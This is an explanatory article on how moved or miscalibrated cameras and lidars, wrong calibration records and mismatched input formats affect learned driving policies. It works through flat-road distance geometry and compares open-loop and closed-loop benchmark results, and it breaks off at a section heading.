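# Moved sensors and mismatched inputs in learned driving models

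## How a driving model depends on the way its sensors are set up

A driving policy is a trained model that turns sensor data into steering and speed, or into a planned path for a car to follow. Nearly all current driving policies are neural networks, which use millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the input into the output. Developers most often train these networks by running recordings of human driving through them and adjusting the weights until the planned paths are close to the ones the humans drove.

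*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines an end-to-end driving system as a program that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a plan, low-level control actions, or both. The idea dates from 1988, when a small network named ALVINN produced steering commands from camera and laser range finder data. For most of the time since, engineers have preferred to split driving into separate programs that detect objects, predict their movement and plan a route between them. An end-to-end system joins these stages so that developers can train them together.

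The model's weights are fitted to recordings from particular sensors in particular places. The training configuration consists of those sensors, their mounting positions, their settings and the data format. An input mismatch is any difference between the training configuration and what the model receives in use. For example, a camera mounted 20 cm higher on a van than on the test cars creates a mismatch, as does a line of code that swaps the red and blue values of every pixel.

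The type of output a policy produces determines how a mismatch affects the car's driving. Some policies output steering and throttle directly, which, as Chen, Wu and colleagues point out, ties the network to the handling of one vehicle. Others output a path and leave the steering to a separate controller. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that paths have become the dominant choice in research, partly because other software can check a path for collisions before the car follows it. But a path consists of points measured in metres from the car, while a camera provides only pixels. The system has to convert between the two at some stage, and that conversion is correct only for a specific camera position.

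### One frame, from lens to steering wheel

openpilot is a convenient example because its code is public. It is a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, and it runs on a small device that owners fix to their own windscreens. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, took the system apart and rebuilt its network. comma.ai has replaced that network since, but the stages are typical.

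A camera lens directs light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells. Automatic exposure control sets how long the cells collect light and how much the electronics amplify the signal. Each cell has a filter that passes one colour, so the raw frame records only one colour value per cell. A processor then fills in the missing colours and converts the frame to a colour format. Most public datasets use RGB, which has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. openpilot uses YUV, which separates brightness from colour, because the conversion takes less computing time.

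Owners mount the device at different heights and angles, so the software estimates how the camera sits. It then warps the picture to resemble one from a standard "virtual camera", crops it to a field of view about 31 degrees wide, and resizes it to 512 pixels wide and 256 high. The software packs each resized picture into six smaller channels, four for brightness and two for colour, and stacks two consecutive frames to form a block of 12 × 128 × 256 values, or 393,216 numbers.

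Many systems also scale the values. Cameras commonly store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while developers often train networks on values between 0 and 1, so a line of code divides each value by 255. Preprocessing means all the steps between sensor and model, from colour conversion to scaling.

The network in the 2022 version reduced each block to 1,024 numbers, combined them with a running memory of earlier frames, and produced five candidate paths. Each path had 33 points in three dimensions and a confidence value. The software chose the path with the highest confidence, a controller calculated the steering needed to follow it, and the command went to the car over its internal data network.

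Later versions put more of this route inside trained networks. In *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai removed the separate optimisation programs that had run between the network and the steering. In the 2026 release, *openpilot 0.11*, the driving policy is a small network that works on two seconds of context at five frames per second, and comma.ai trained it entirely inside a learned simulator, a second network that generates driving video. The policy still depends on a training configuration, because the simulator learned from video recorded by comma.ai's own devices and generates a narrow and a wide view, as their cameras do.

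### The numbers that describe a camera

Two sets of numbers, extrinsics and intrinsics, relate a camera's pixels to places in the world. Extrinsics are a sensor's position and orientation relative to the vehicle. Orientation includes pitch, the up-down angle, and yaw, the left-right angle. Imatest, which makes camera-testing software, defines extrinsics more generally in its glossary *Geometric Camera Models*, relative to a world coordinate system. Intrinsics are a camera's own geometry, chiefly its focal length and image centre. The two road-facing cameras on a comma.ai device are in nearly the same place but have very different intrinsics. A third-party guide to the code, ai-hpc, lists a focal length of 8.0 for the main camera and 1.71 for the wide one.

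The calibration record is the stored set of extrinsics and intrinsics that the software uses. In NVIDIA's DriveWorks, a toolkit for building self-driving software, this record is called a "rig configuration". NVIDIA's *Intrinsic Camera Models* describes functions that use such values to convert a pixel into a ray through space and back again. The record may no longer match the hardware, even if it was accurate when the measurements were made.

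Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, write the arrangement down compactly. For each camera, K is a 3 × 3 table with the intrinsics, R a 3 × 3 table with the rotation, and d the camera's position on the car. If a pixel lies at column u and row v, and the object in it is at depth D, then its place relative to the car is

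p = R (K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ · D) + d

K⁻¹ first converts the pixel to a direction, then D scales that direction to the right distance, R rotates the result from the camera's axes to the car's, and d accounts for the camera's offset from the car's origin. A wrong value in K, R or d shifts p, and no other term in the formula corrects the error.

Systems differ in where they use the record. openpilot applies it in the warp, before the network. Hashimoto and colleagues feed positions computed with this formula into the network itself. A plain camera-to-steering network has no record, and anything it has learned about the camera's position is stored in its weights, where nobody can edit it.

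### Why a wrong input raises no error

A network receives an array of numbers with a shape, such as 480 rows by 640 columns by 3 channels, and a number type. The array includes no information about what the channels mean, what range the values should have or where the camera was.

Software catches an input with the wrong shape. In *Creating yuyv dataset problem*, a post on the forum of the chip maker Hailo, a developer gives pictures with two values per pixel to a network that takes three. The program stops with an error because (480, 640, 2) does not match (480, 640, 3). If the pictures had three channels in the wrong order, the shapes would have matched and the program would have run. A shape check also misses a tilted camera, or values between 0 and 1 when the training data went up to 255. Multiplication and addition work on any numbers, so a driving model still computes a path of the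 right shape from such inputs.

Programmers therefore have to learn the meaning of the channels from documentation. Luxonis, a maker of camera hardware, offers a model that finds vehicles, lane lines and drivable road. On the model's web page, it specifies the input as "BGR un-normalized image", which means the channels are in blue, green, red order and the pixel values are not scaled. A programmer who misses this line and supplies scaled RGB gets no warning.

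### Moved sensors, stale records and wrong formats

Three situations produce an input mismatch, and they call for different remedies.

In one case, the sensor has moved and a person or program has updated the calibration record. Suppose an owner takes an openpilot device off the windscreen and sticks it back a little lower. As Chen, Tang and colleagues describe, the owner then drives along a long, straight road at a fairly steady speed while the software works out the new extrinsics, and a background process keeps adjusting them afterwards. The record is then accurate again, but the camera's view still differs slightly from the old one.

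A sensor can move without anyone updating the software's record of its position and angle. For example, a garage might replace a windscreen, refit the camera one degree off its original angle, and return the car without running the calibration. The software then processes images from the refitted camera using the old calibration values.

Inputs can also be mismatched when the sensor has not moved but its calibration record or data format is wrong, and inspecting the bracket will not reveal this kind of fault. For example, a technician might copy the calibration file from a different model of car, or a software update might start delivering images in BGR instead of RGB.

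A driving model can plan worse with correct extrinsics (the record of how its cameras are mounted) than with outdated ones. Hashimoto and colleagues rendered street scenes as if every camera had moved one metre along the length of the car. When they gave their model the correct new extrinsics, its planned paths missed the human ones by 6.61 m on average. When they put the old extrinsics back into the position calculation, the error fell to 0.51 m, close to the 0.49 m with unmoved cameras. The model had trained with a single camera arrangement, and the true positions produced inputs unlike any in its training data. This is one model and one kind of movement, so the result is little reason to use outdated extrinsics in general. Experiments with moved cameras are also hard to interpret without knowing which extrinsics the software used.

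Input mismatches differ from dirt, bad weather, broken sensors and deliberate attacks. Mud on a lens or thick fog keeps information from reaching the sensor, and a broken sensor delivers noise, a frozen picture or nothing. In an input mismatch, the sensor works and the picture is sharp. The error also stays the same in every frame unless something moves again, so software with the right values can reverse much of it, for example by swapping two channels back or undoing a rotation, but no software can recover the stretch of road hidden behind mud. An attacker chooses a disturbance to cause a particular mistake, whereas a mismatch from something like a loose bracket is accidental.

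### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs a policy on recorded data, and its output does not move the car. The usual score is the L2 error, the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path a human drove. For a path with T points it is

L2 = (1/T) · Σ ‖planned point − human point‖

Researchers often add a collision rate, the percentage of planned paths that would hit another road user's recorded position. These tests take few resources to run, use real sensor data, and produce the same result each time. The 6.61 m and 0.51 m above are open-loop figures.

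In a closed-loop test, the model's output controls a real or simulated car and so changes what the cameras record next. Most such tests run in a simulator, commonly CARLA, and score how much of a route the car completes, with deductions for collisions and other infractions. A model that drives well in a simulator may still drive badly on a road. Scores also vary between runs, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of about 5 points out of 100 for the same model.

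Wang and colleagues compared open-loop L2 error with closed-loop driving score for seven driving models. UniAD had the lowest L2 error, 0.73 m, but the second-worst driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, 65.89, with an L2 error of 0.92 m. Models with lower error tended to drive better, but the rank correlation was weak (−0.36) and not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Seven models are too few to rule out a relation, but the results show that the model with the lowest L2 error can be a poor driver. Newer open-loop scores that reward progress and penalise collisions matched the driving scores much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight models, though they still ranked some models in the wrong order.

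Another weakness of L2 error, which matters especially when cameras move, is that a model can score well without using camera images. Hashimoto and colleagues' comparison includes AD-MLP, which receives only ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and steering). Its L2 error is 0.29 m wherever the cameras are placed, while the camera-based models have errors of 0.48 to 0.72 m with their cameras in the original position. A model can score well by extrapolating because a car carries on roughly as before on most stretches of recorded road. A small rise in L2 error after a camera has moved may therefore mean that the policy copes with the new view, or that it made little use of the view to begin with.

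Guan and colleagues give four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop tests keep the policy in situations that the human driver created. They penalise safe paths that differ from the human's, and they usually leave out both the reactions of other traffic and violations of the rules. Closed-loop results depend on the controller and the simulator. For input mismatches, the human-created situations are probably the most serious problem. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* that, in use, a policy's output determines its next input, and small errors accumulate until the car is in a position that the training data never contained.

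A simplified calculation makes the difference plain. Say that a slightly turned camera pushes the car b = 2 cm to the left at every planning step, and that the policy corrects a fraction k of whatever sideways offset x the car already has:

next x = (1 − k) · x + b

The car's offset from the centre of the lane settles at b/k, where b is the 2 cm error added at each step and k is the fraction of the offset that the policy corrects at each step. If the policy corrects a tenth of the offset, the car ends up 20 cm from the centre, which a passenger might not notice. If it corrects a hundredth, the car ends up 2 m off, well over the line in an ordinary lane. If it corrects nothing, the car drifts 2 cm further at every step until it leaves the road. In recorded data, the human driver has already brought the car back to the centre before each frame, so the offset x is always zero and all three policies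 have the same error of 2 cm.

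## What a moved camera or lidar does to distance and direction

The 2 cm error in that calculation was invented. The real error depends on how the camera has moved and on how far ahead the road point lies. On a flat road, school geometry is enough to calculate it.

### Distance from a flat road

Take a camera at height h above a flat road, pointing straight ahead so that the horizon runs through the middle of the picture. The line of sight to a road point at distance Z drops h metres over Z metres. Inside the camera, the same line drops y pixels over the focal length f, which engineers also express in pixels. The two triangles have the same shape, so y/f = h/Z, and

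y = f · h / Z

Here y is the number of pixels between the horizon and the point. Software can solve the formula for the distance Z. It finds the row of the picture where another car's tyres meet the road, then calculates Z = f · h / y. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes this method as already known.

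The same pixel also gives the point's sideways position, X = x · Z / f, where x is the pixel's distance to the left or right of the picture's centre, in pixels. Substituting the formula for Z gives X = h · x / y, the form that *UniDrive* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses to place pixels on the ground.

Suppose f is 1000 pixels and the camera was 1.5 m above the road when the training data were made. A road point 10 m away then lies 150 pixels below the horizon, one at 30 m lies 50 pixels below it, and one at 100 m lies 15. The 70 m of road between the last two points fit into 35 rows of pixels, so a shift of a few rows changes the estimated distance far more there than close to the car. From here on, the camera changes but the model still uses 1.5 m, 1000 pixels and the old horizon.

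### A higher or lower camera

Someone moves the camera to a van, where it sits 2.5 m above the road. The tyres of a car 30 m away now appear 1000 × 2.5 / 30 = 83.3 pixels below the horizon. The model divides 1500 by 83.3 and estimates that the car is 18 m away.

Raising a camera leaves the horizon at the same place in the picture but moves points on the ground down. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that raising the camera by ΔH moves a point at distance Z down by f · ΔH / Z pixels. When the camera goes from 1.5 m to 2.5 m, the shift is 33 pixels at 30 m and 10 pixels at 100 m. Every estimated distance is multiplied by the ratio of the old height to the new one, 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

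Sideways offsets are also multiplied by 0.6, because X = h · x / y uses the same wrong height. A lane 3.5 m wide comes out at 2.1 m, barely wider than a car, and a bend with a radius of 500 m comes out at 300 m. The model's map of the road is at 60% scale, but every direction in it is correct. Speeds measured from the picture shrink by the same factor. If a car 30 m ahead is closing at 10 m/s, the model computes 18 m and 6 m/s, so the time until the two cars meet is still three seconds.

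Lowering the camera is more dangerous, because the model overestimates distances. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) compares vehicle types in a simulator, with a subcompact car's cameras mounted 50 cm lower than an SUV's. Lowering the camera in the example by 50 cm, from 1.5 m to 1 m, would make a car 30 m away seem 45 m away.

Differences of this size already exist between public datasets. In *GVDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) estimated camera heights for five driving datasets, from 1.46 m for DDAD to 2.15 m for Waymo. If the flat-road formula used DDAD's height on a Waymo image, it would place a car that is 30 m away at about 20 m.

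### A tilted camera

If the camera is back at 1.5 m but its bracket sags so that it points one degree downward, the whole scene moves up the picture by f · tan 1°, or about 17.5 pixels. The tyres of the car at 30 m are then 32.5 pixels below the assumed horizon instead of 50, so the model estimates the car's distance as 1500/32.5 = 46 m.

The same tilt has little effect close to the car, where a point at 10 m comes out at about 11 m. But a road point at 100 m, which should be 15 pixels below the horizon, now lies 2.5 pixels above it, so the formula gives about −600 m, which is behind the car. The formula gives a negative distance for all road beyond 86 m. Koledić and colleagues have the same problem with their version of the formula, which includes pitch, and they limit their network's output to 80 m to keep training stable.

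Szulc and Iwanowski (2026), in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping*, derive how fast such errors grow. They had fixed monitoring cameras in mind, but the geometry is the same. If the assumed horizon is wrong by ε pixels, the distance error is roughly

ΔZ ≈ ε · Z² / (f · h)

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the error. A one-pixel shift, about 0.06 degrees of pitch, produces an error of 0.6 m at 30 m and nearly 7 m at 100 m. The approximation holds only while ε is much smaller than y. For one degree of tilt at 30 m, it gives an error of 10.5 m, but the actual error is 16 m.

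A downward tilt stretches apparent widths along with distances, so a 3.5 m lane seems 4 m wide at 10 m and 5.4 m wide at 30 m, and its parallel edges seem to spread apart. A car 30 m away that is closing at 10 m/s seems further off than it is but approaching at almost 24 m/s. An upward tilt has the opposite effect and makes the same car seem 22 m away.

Roll, a rotation about the viewing direction, raises one side of the picture and lowers the other. One degree of roll makes a car at 30 m in the next lane appear a little over a metre too near or too far, depending on which side of the road it is on.

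### Yaw, small shifts and a different lens

One degree of yaw shifts the scene sideways by about 17.5 pixels, with no vertical shift. Distances stay correct, but everything appears rotated around the car by one degree. The sideways error at distance Z is Z · tan 1°, which is 17 cm at 10 m, 52 cm at 30 m and 1.75 m at 100 m. At 100 m, the middle of the lane appears to lie on the lane line. Whether the car then drifts depends on how the policy reacts to the images that follow.

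If the camera moves one metre forward, everything appears one metre nearer, whether it is 10 m or 100 m away. Stein and colleagues subtract the distance between the camera and the front bumper from each measurement, because the bumper is where the gap that matters in a crash begins. If the camera moves one metre back and that number isn't updated, every gap seems one metre longer than it is. This error is serious in a car park, though trivial on a motorway. Similarly, moving the camera 20 cm to the left makes everything appear 20 cm too far to the right.

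A longer lens enlarges the picture. With f = 1200, the tyres at 30 m appear 60 pixels below the horizon, and the model puts the car at 25 m. All its distance estimates shrink by a factor of 1000/1200 = 0.83. Sideways offsets stay correct because X = h · x / y does not include focal length and the enlargement affects x and y equally. Since the road is compressed only lengthwise, bends look tighter, and a radius of 500 m becomes about 350 m.

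Preprocessing can cause the same errors. Because the focal length f is measured in pixels, enlarging an image by 20% has the same effect as using a 20% longer lens. Cropping it 17 or 18 rows too high or too low has about the same effect as pitching the camera by one degree.

| Change to the camera | Point at 10 m | Point at 30 m | Point at 100 m | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m higher | 6 m | 18 m | 60 m | multiplied by 0.6 |
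| 0.5 m lower | 15 m | 45 m | 150 m | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 1° down | 11 m | 46 m | above the horizon | stretched more with distance |
| 1° up | 9 m | 22 m | 46 m | squeezed more with distance |
| 1° of yaw | 10 m | 30 m | 100 m | off by 0.17, 0.52 and 1.75 m |
| 1 m forward | 9 m | 29 m | 99 m | correct |
| 20 cm sideways | 10 m | 30 m | 100 m | off by 0.2 m everywhere |
| Focal length 20% longer | 8.3 m | 25 m | 83 m | correct |

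The two pitch rows are the most worrying for a car on a fast road. At 30 m and beyond, a degree of tilt causes about as much error as a metre of extra height, or more, and it is much harder to notice because it is almost invisible from the driver's seat.

### Roads that are not flat

A slope has the same effect as a tilted camera. If the road begins to climb at 1.75% just ahead of a car that is still on the level, each road point moves up the picture by 17.5 pixels, the same shift that one degree of downward pitch causes. A speed bump briefly has this effect too, because it tips the whole car. Stein and colleagues therefore devote part of their patent application to tracking the horizon from frame to frame.

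Kumar and colleagues defend the flat-road assumption as reasonable for most driving within some distance, and note that slopes in nearly all real datasets are below 10 degrees. That is a weak defence for distance measurement, since a 2-degree slope is enough to make a car 50 m away appear above the horizon, where a flat-road calculation can't place it. They also describe a remedy in which a network predicts a separate slope for each pixel, but they did not test it.

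The formula also requires the point where an object meets the ground. It does not work for a traffic light, or for a car whose tyres are hidden behind another car. If the software mistakes the lower edge of a lorry's overhanging rear for the point of contact, the formula gives too long a distance.

Slopes and bumps add a good deal of pitch variation to recordings from a single car, so a network can learn something about coping with it. The same recordings contain almost no variation in camera height.

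### What no correction can restore

Software that knows the camera's true angles can undo a rotation almost perfectly, because turning a camera about its lens changes where each line of sight lands in the picture but not the lines of sight themselves. The software can't recover only the parts of the border that moved out of view, which for one degree of yaw are about 25 columns on one side of a picture 1280 pixels wide.

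Moving the camera to a new place is harder to undo, because near things shift more than far ones and the software must know or guess how far away everything is. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) assumed that the world was flat. To make training pictures that looked as if the car had drifted sideways in its lane, they left everything above the horizon alone and shifted each row of pixels below it sideways in proportion to its distance from the horizon.

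Shifting the image as if everything below the horizon were flat road is exactly right for the road surface. Moving the camera 20 cm sideways shifts a road point 30 m away by 6.7 pixels. But if a car at that distance is as tall as the camera, its roof is on the horizon, so its tyres shift by 6.7 pixels while its roof stays put, and the car appears to lean. Bojarski and colleagues knew about these distortions and found that the shifted images improved training anyway.

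Transforming an image cannot recover what the camera never recorded. Suppose a car 1.5 m tall is 10 m ahead on a flat road. A camera 2.5 m high sees over the car's roof to the road from 25 m onward. A camera 1.5 m high sees none of the road beyond the car, so software that converts its image to the higher view has to invent that part of the road.

The car's bonnet can cause a similar loss. If its front edge is 1 m high and 1.5 m in front of the camera, a camera at 1.5 m can see the road from 4.5 m onward. At 1.2 m, it can see the road only from 9 m, and at 1 m it can't see the road at all. Kumar and colleagues left the lowest camera position out of their tests because the bonnet blocked the view. A bonnet that appears higher in the picture can also look like an obstacle. With the camera at 1.2 m, the bonnet's edge is 133 pixels below the horizon, which is where the formula places the base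 of an object standing on the road 11 m away.

A longer lens narrows the view. In the example, a picture 1280 pixels wide would cover 56 degrees instead of 65, which could leave out a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. A shorter lens keeps the pedestrian in view but captures each distant car in fewer pixels, and enlarging the picture afterwards does not restore the lost detail.

### The same mistakes with a lidar

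A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so it measures distance directly and needs no assumption about the road. Each pulse gives a point q in the lidar's own coordinates. Software converts it to the car's coordinates with the lidar's extrinsics, a rotation R and an offset d:

p = R · q + d

Engineers call this a rigid transform because it moves the whole point cloud without changing its shape. If d is wrong, all points shift by the same amount. If a lidar is one metre higher than recorded, the road and everything on it appear one metre too low, but the car at 30 m still appears at 30 m. The camera in the same position put it at 18 m.

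If R is wrong, the lidar cloud turns, and each point moves by roughly its distance times the angle. One degree of yaw moves a car at 30 m sideways by 52 cm, just as with a camera. One degree of downward pitch changes the car's distance by only about 3 cm, compared with 16 m for the camera, but it changes the height much more. A flat road seems to climb, and at 30 m it appears half a metre too high. Software that treats everything more than 30 cm above the road as an obstacle would report the road itself as one from about 17 m onward. An equal upward tilt makes the road seem to sink, and a box half a metre tall at 30 m then appears entirely below the assumed road level.

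Correct extrinsics remove all of these errors, but the point cloud from a new mounting position still differs from the training data. Many lidars spin a fixed set of beams, and each beam that points downward traces a ring on the road. A beam at angle α below the horizontal meets the road at a distance of h / tan α, where h is the lidar's height. From a height of 1.5 m, beams at 4 and 2 degrees trace rings at 21 m and 43 m. From 2.5 m, the rings are at 36 m and 72 m, and the gap between them grows from 22 m to 36 m. Raising the lidar also widens the empty circle around the car, from a radius of 5.6 m to 9.3 m if the lowest beam points 15 degrees down.

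Changing a lidar's height also changes the shadows behind obstacles. An obstacle half a metre tall and 20 m away hides 10 m of road from a lidar at 1.5 m, but only 5 m from one at 2.5 m. A network trained on one pattern of rings and shadows then receives a different one, even though every point is in the right place. Researchers have studied where to put lidars for the best detection, but Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that work on sensor placement had largely overlooked how to adapt a model to a different arrangement.

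### Networks that measure distance in other ways

Nobody programs the flat-road formula into an end-to-end driving policy, but a network may learn something equivalent. In *GenDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023) point out that when the camera never moves, a network can link each row of the picture directly to a distance without working out f or h. They trained a network to estimate distance in the CARLA simulator with one camera arrangement and then changed one value at a time, for example lowering the camera from 1.5 m to 1.2 m. The broken link between rows and distances explained most but not all of the errors, so the network must also have used cues that they could not identify. Stretching the picture horizontally hardly affected the estimated distances, as the formula predicts.

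An older experiment shows how strong this habit can be. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) pasted cars into street scenes and gave the edited images to the network MonoDepth. When they shrank a car but kept its tyres on the same image row, the estimated distance did not change. When they moved the car up the image without changing its size, the estimated distance increased.

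MonoDepth partly corrected for pitch. The horizon implied by its distances moved by 60 to 71% of the true shift, depending on the test. If a model in the worked example corrected as much, one degree of downward tilt would make it estimate 30 m as 33 to 35 m, instead of 46 m with no correction. These results come from one network trained on one dataset, and newer networks may correct more or less.

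Another way to judge distance is by size. If a car is S metres wide and s pixels wide in the picture, its distance is Z = f · S / s, where f is the focal length. Camera height does not appear in this formula, and tilt has almost no effect. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) applies the idea to the characters on number plates and calculates that, for a camera pitched at 3 degrees, a one-degree error in that angle changes the distance by 0.09%, or under 3 cm at 30 m. But the method needs an object of known size, and a wrong focal length distorts its results as badly as before. Networks can also use other cues. *DepthCues* (2024) tests vision models on six depth cues, including shadows, perspective and the way one object covers another.

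Networks use a mixture of cues, so the flat-road formula is a poor predictor of any particular network's errors. Kumar and colleagues raised the cameras in CARLA by 0.76 m and tested the distance estimates of a detector trained at normal car height. If that height was about 1.5 m, as in the dataset they imitated, the formula would make a car 30 m away seem about 10 m too near. The detector's estimates were too short by 0.63 m on average. Individual errors could be much larger, because errors in opposite directions cancel in this average and it includes only cars that the detector had outlined well in the image.

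They also tested a version that calculates distance from the road and receives the new camera height. The formula should then be exact, since 2500/83.3 is again 30 m, but the distances were 0.55 m too long on average. Kumar and colleagues derive this trend by assuming that the tyres barely shift in the picture, but in the example the shift is 33 pixels out of 83. More likely, the network, which was trained at one height, marked the point where the tyres meet the road too high in the picture. If so, the correct extrinsics fixed the formula but not the contact point it takes from the network.

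## How much driving models lose when sensors move

Kumar and colleagues measured distances, but a car can drive acceptably even when its distances are slightly wrong, so researchers have to let a policy drive to find out how a moved sensor affects driving. Stelzer, Pirklbauer and colleagues (2024), in *On Camera and LiDAR Positions in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser, a policy that plans from both camera images and a lidar point cloud.

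CARLA's driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. On CARLA's official test routes, *TransFuser* (2022) reports a driving score of 61, with 87% route completion and an infraction score of 0.71. A version without lidar had almost the same infraction score (0.72) but completed only 66% of the route, so its driving score was 45. A policy can lose points by getting stuck or by driving badly, and readers can't tell which from the driving score alone.

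Stelzer and colleagues compared four configurations of three forward-facing cameras and a lidar. Some were close to the rear-view mirror or above it, one was at the centre of the roof, and one was so high that no real car could use it. Because CARLA's traffic behaves differently in every run, they recorded the data for all four configurations in a single run, so every version of the model learned from the same traffic.

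Sensor positions near and above the mirror gave better driving scores than the roof centre or the very high position. Every measure got worse when the training and test positions differed. Training on a mix of positions recovered a significant part of the lost infraction score. Because the reported recovery is in infractions, mixed training probably made the car drive more safely, but did not necessarily get it further along its route.

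Moving a sensor can worsen a driving model's performance for two reasons. The new position may have a worse view of the road, and the model wasn't trained on data from that position. Only the first reason applies to a second model trained with the sensor in the new position, so the performance gap between the two models, when both are tested there, is the loss due to the mismatch. Without that second model, researchers can't tell how much of the loss retraining would recover.

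### Recorded streets seen from shifted cameras

Real recordings with moved cameras are rare, because a test car usually carries only one set of cameras. In *VR-Drive*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) rendered the images instead. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving recorded with six cameras covering the full circle around the car. For each of its 150 test scenes, software built a 3D model of the street and traffic from the recorded images, which took more than eight hours per scene on one graphics card. The software then rendered what the six cameras would have recorded from other positions. Cho and colleagues checked the results and discarded four scenes that had come out badly.

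The test set shifts the cameras in five ways: pitched 5 degrees in one direction, pitched 10 degrees in the other, raised 1 m, lowered 0.7 m, and moved 1 m forward. The human driver's path stays the same in all five, so researchers can calculate L2 errors and collision rates as usual.

Hashimoto and colleagues later added two models to the scores published by Cho and colleagues: World4Drive, which learns to predict how a scene will develop, and their own extension of it. The table gives the L2 error in metres, averaged over the first three seconds of the planned path, with the collision rate in per cent in brackets. It omits AD-MLP, which uses no cameras.

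| Cameras | BEV-Planner | VAD | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive | World4Drive | Hashimoto and colleagues' model | VR-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved | 0.55 (0.22) | 0.72 (0.22) | 0.61 (0.08) | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.48 (0.26) | 0.49 (0.32) | 0.60 (0.06) |
| Pitch +5° | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.68 (0.28) | 0.66 (0.15) | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.83 (0.48) | 0.54 (0.30) | 0.60 (0.06) |
| Pitch −10° | 0.54 (0.76) | 1.02 (0.88) | 0.96 (0.23) | 0.96 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.36) | 0.69 (0.21) | 0.70 (0.11) |
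| 1 m higher | 0.57 (0.29) | 0.73 (0.47) | 0.87 (0.54) | 1.46 (0.81) | 1.06 (1.29) | 0.63 (0.42) | 0.69 (0.11) |
| 0.7 m lower | 0.58 (0.64) | 0.74 (0.22) | 1.01 (0.30) | 1.21 (0.20) | 5.01 (5.44) | 0.90 (0.46) | 0.69 (0.14) |
| 1 m forward | 0.58 (0.28) | 0.71 (0.26) | 1.27 (0.31) | 1.57 (0.41) | 7.10 (6.40) | 6.61 (5.21) | 0.72 (0.13) |

VR-Drive is the only model in the table trained with views from moved cameras, and the range of those views included all five shifts. Its scores show what such training can achieve, so they don't measure how much an ordinary model loses.

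World4Drive had the lowest error of these models with unmoved cameras and the highest with the cameras moved 1 m forward, when its paths were on average 7.10 m from the human drivers' paths. The same shift nearly tripled DiffusionDrive's error, from 0.57 to 1.57 m, and raised its error for the point three seconds ahead from 0.90 to 2.30 m. VAD's average error barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71 m.

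No single shift is the worst for every model. VAD did worst with the 10-degree pitch, but World4Drive handled that pitch better than a 5-degree pitch in the opposite direction. The worst shift for a model can also depend on the measure. DiffusionDrive had its largest L2 error with the cameras moved forward, but its planned paths hit other road users twice as often with the cameras 1 m higher. The sizes of the shifts are somewhat arbitrary, and a set with a 2-degree pitch and a 2 m change in height would have given a different ranking. The smallest rotation in the set is 5 degrees, so the scores are a poor guide to the effect of a bracket that sags by 1 degree.

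This order differs from what flat-road geometry predicts, which is that a 10-degree pitch does far more damage than a 1 m move forward. Most of these models use the cameras' extrinsics to convert pixels to positions, so they can largely correct for a known rotation. The input still differs from anything in the training data, and how much that matters depends on the model's design.

VAD's stable L2 error is limited evidence that it tolerates moved cameras. With the cameras 1 m higher, the error rose by only 1 cm, but the collision rate more than doubled, from 0.22% to 0.47%. A 10-degree pitch slightly lowered BEV-Planner's L2 error but more than tripled its collision rate. However, these collision rates come from few events. The test scenes contain roughly 6,000 labelled frames, so 0.22% is about 13 of them, and frames from the same scene are likely to fail together. A rise to 6.40% is large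 enough to be meaningful despite this, unlike a rise from 0.08% to 0.11%.

### The same shifts with the car in motion

Cho and colleagues also tested the five shifts in closed loop, on a fifth of the routes in a CARLA benchmark of short drives. They used two older policies, TCP and ST-P3, with the developers' published weights.

TCP had a driving score of 92.7 with its camera in the original position. It scored 91.1 with the camera 1 m forward and 88.5 with it 1 m higher. With the 10-degree pitch it scored 4.7, and with the camera 0.7 m lower it scored zero because the car covered none of the route. Cho and colleagues mention that some models failed to start driving in the hardest cases, but they do not explain TCP's zero. One possible cause is that the lowered camera filmed part of the car, like the bonnet in the worked example.

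ST-P3, by contrast, completed every route with every camera position, but its driving score fell from 44.2 to between 23.9 and 41.0 because it committed more infractions. On a public road, this would be more dangerous than failing to pull away, which the car's owner would notice immediately.

Open-loop tests can miss large losses from moved cameras, as BEV-Planner's results show. None of the shifts changed its L2 error on the nuScenes images by more than 4 cm, but in CARLA every shift cut its driving score by more than half, from 17.3 to between 7.3 and 8.5. BEV-Planner drove badly even before the cameras were moved, though, and it covered about 29% of the route wherever they were.

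Small differences in this test are unreliable. VR-Drive scored 84.0 with unmoved cameras and 98.4 with cameras 1 m higher, a position its driving data did not contain. The higher score probably means that a few routes happened to go well, not that the model drives better from there. TCP's collapse is far too large to explain this way. The same is probably true of the drop for a version of VR-Drive without its additions, from 76.5 to an average of 48.3 over the five shifts.

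### From an SUV to a small car

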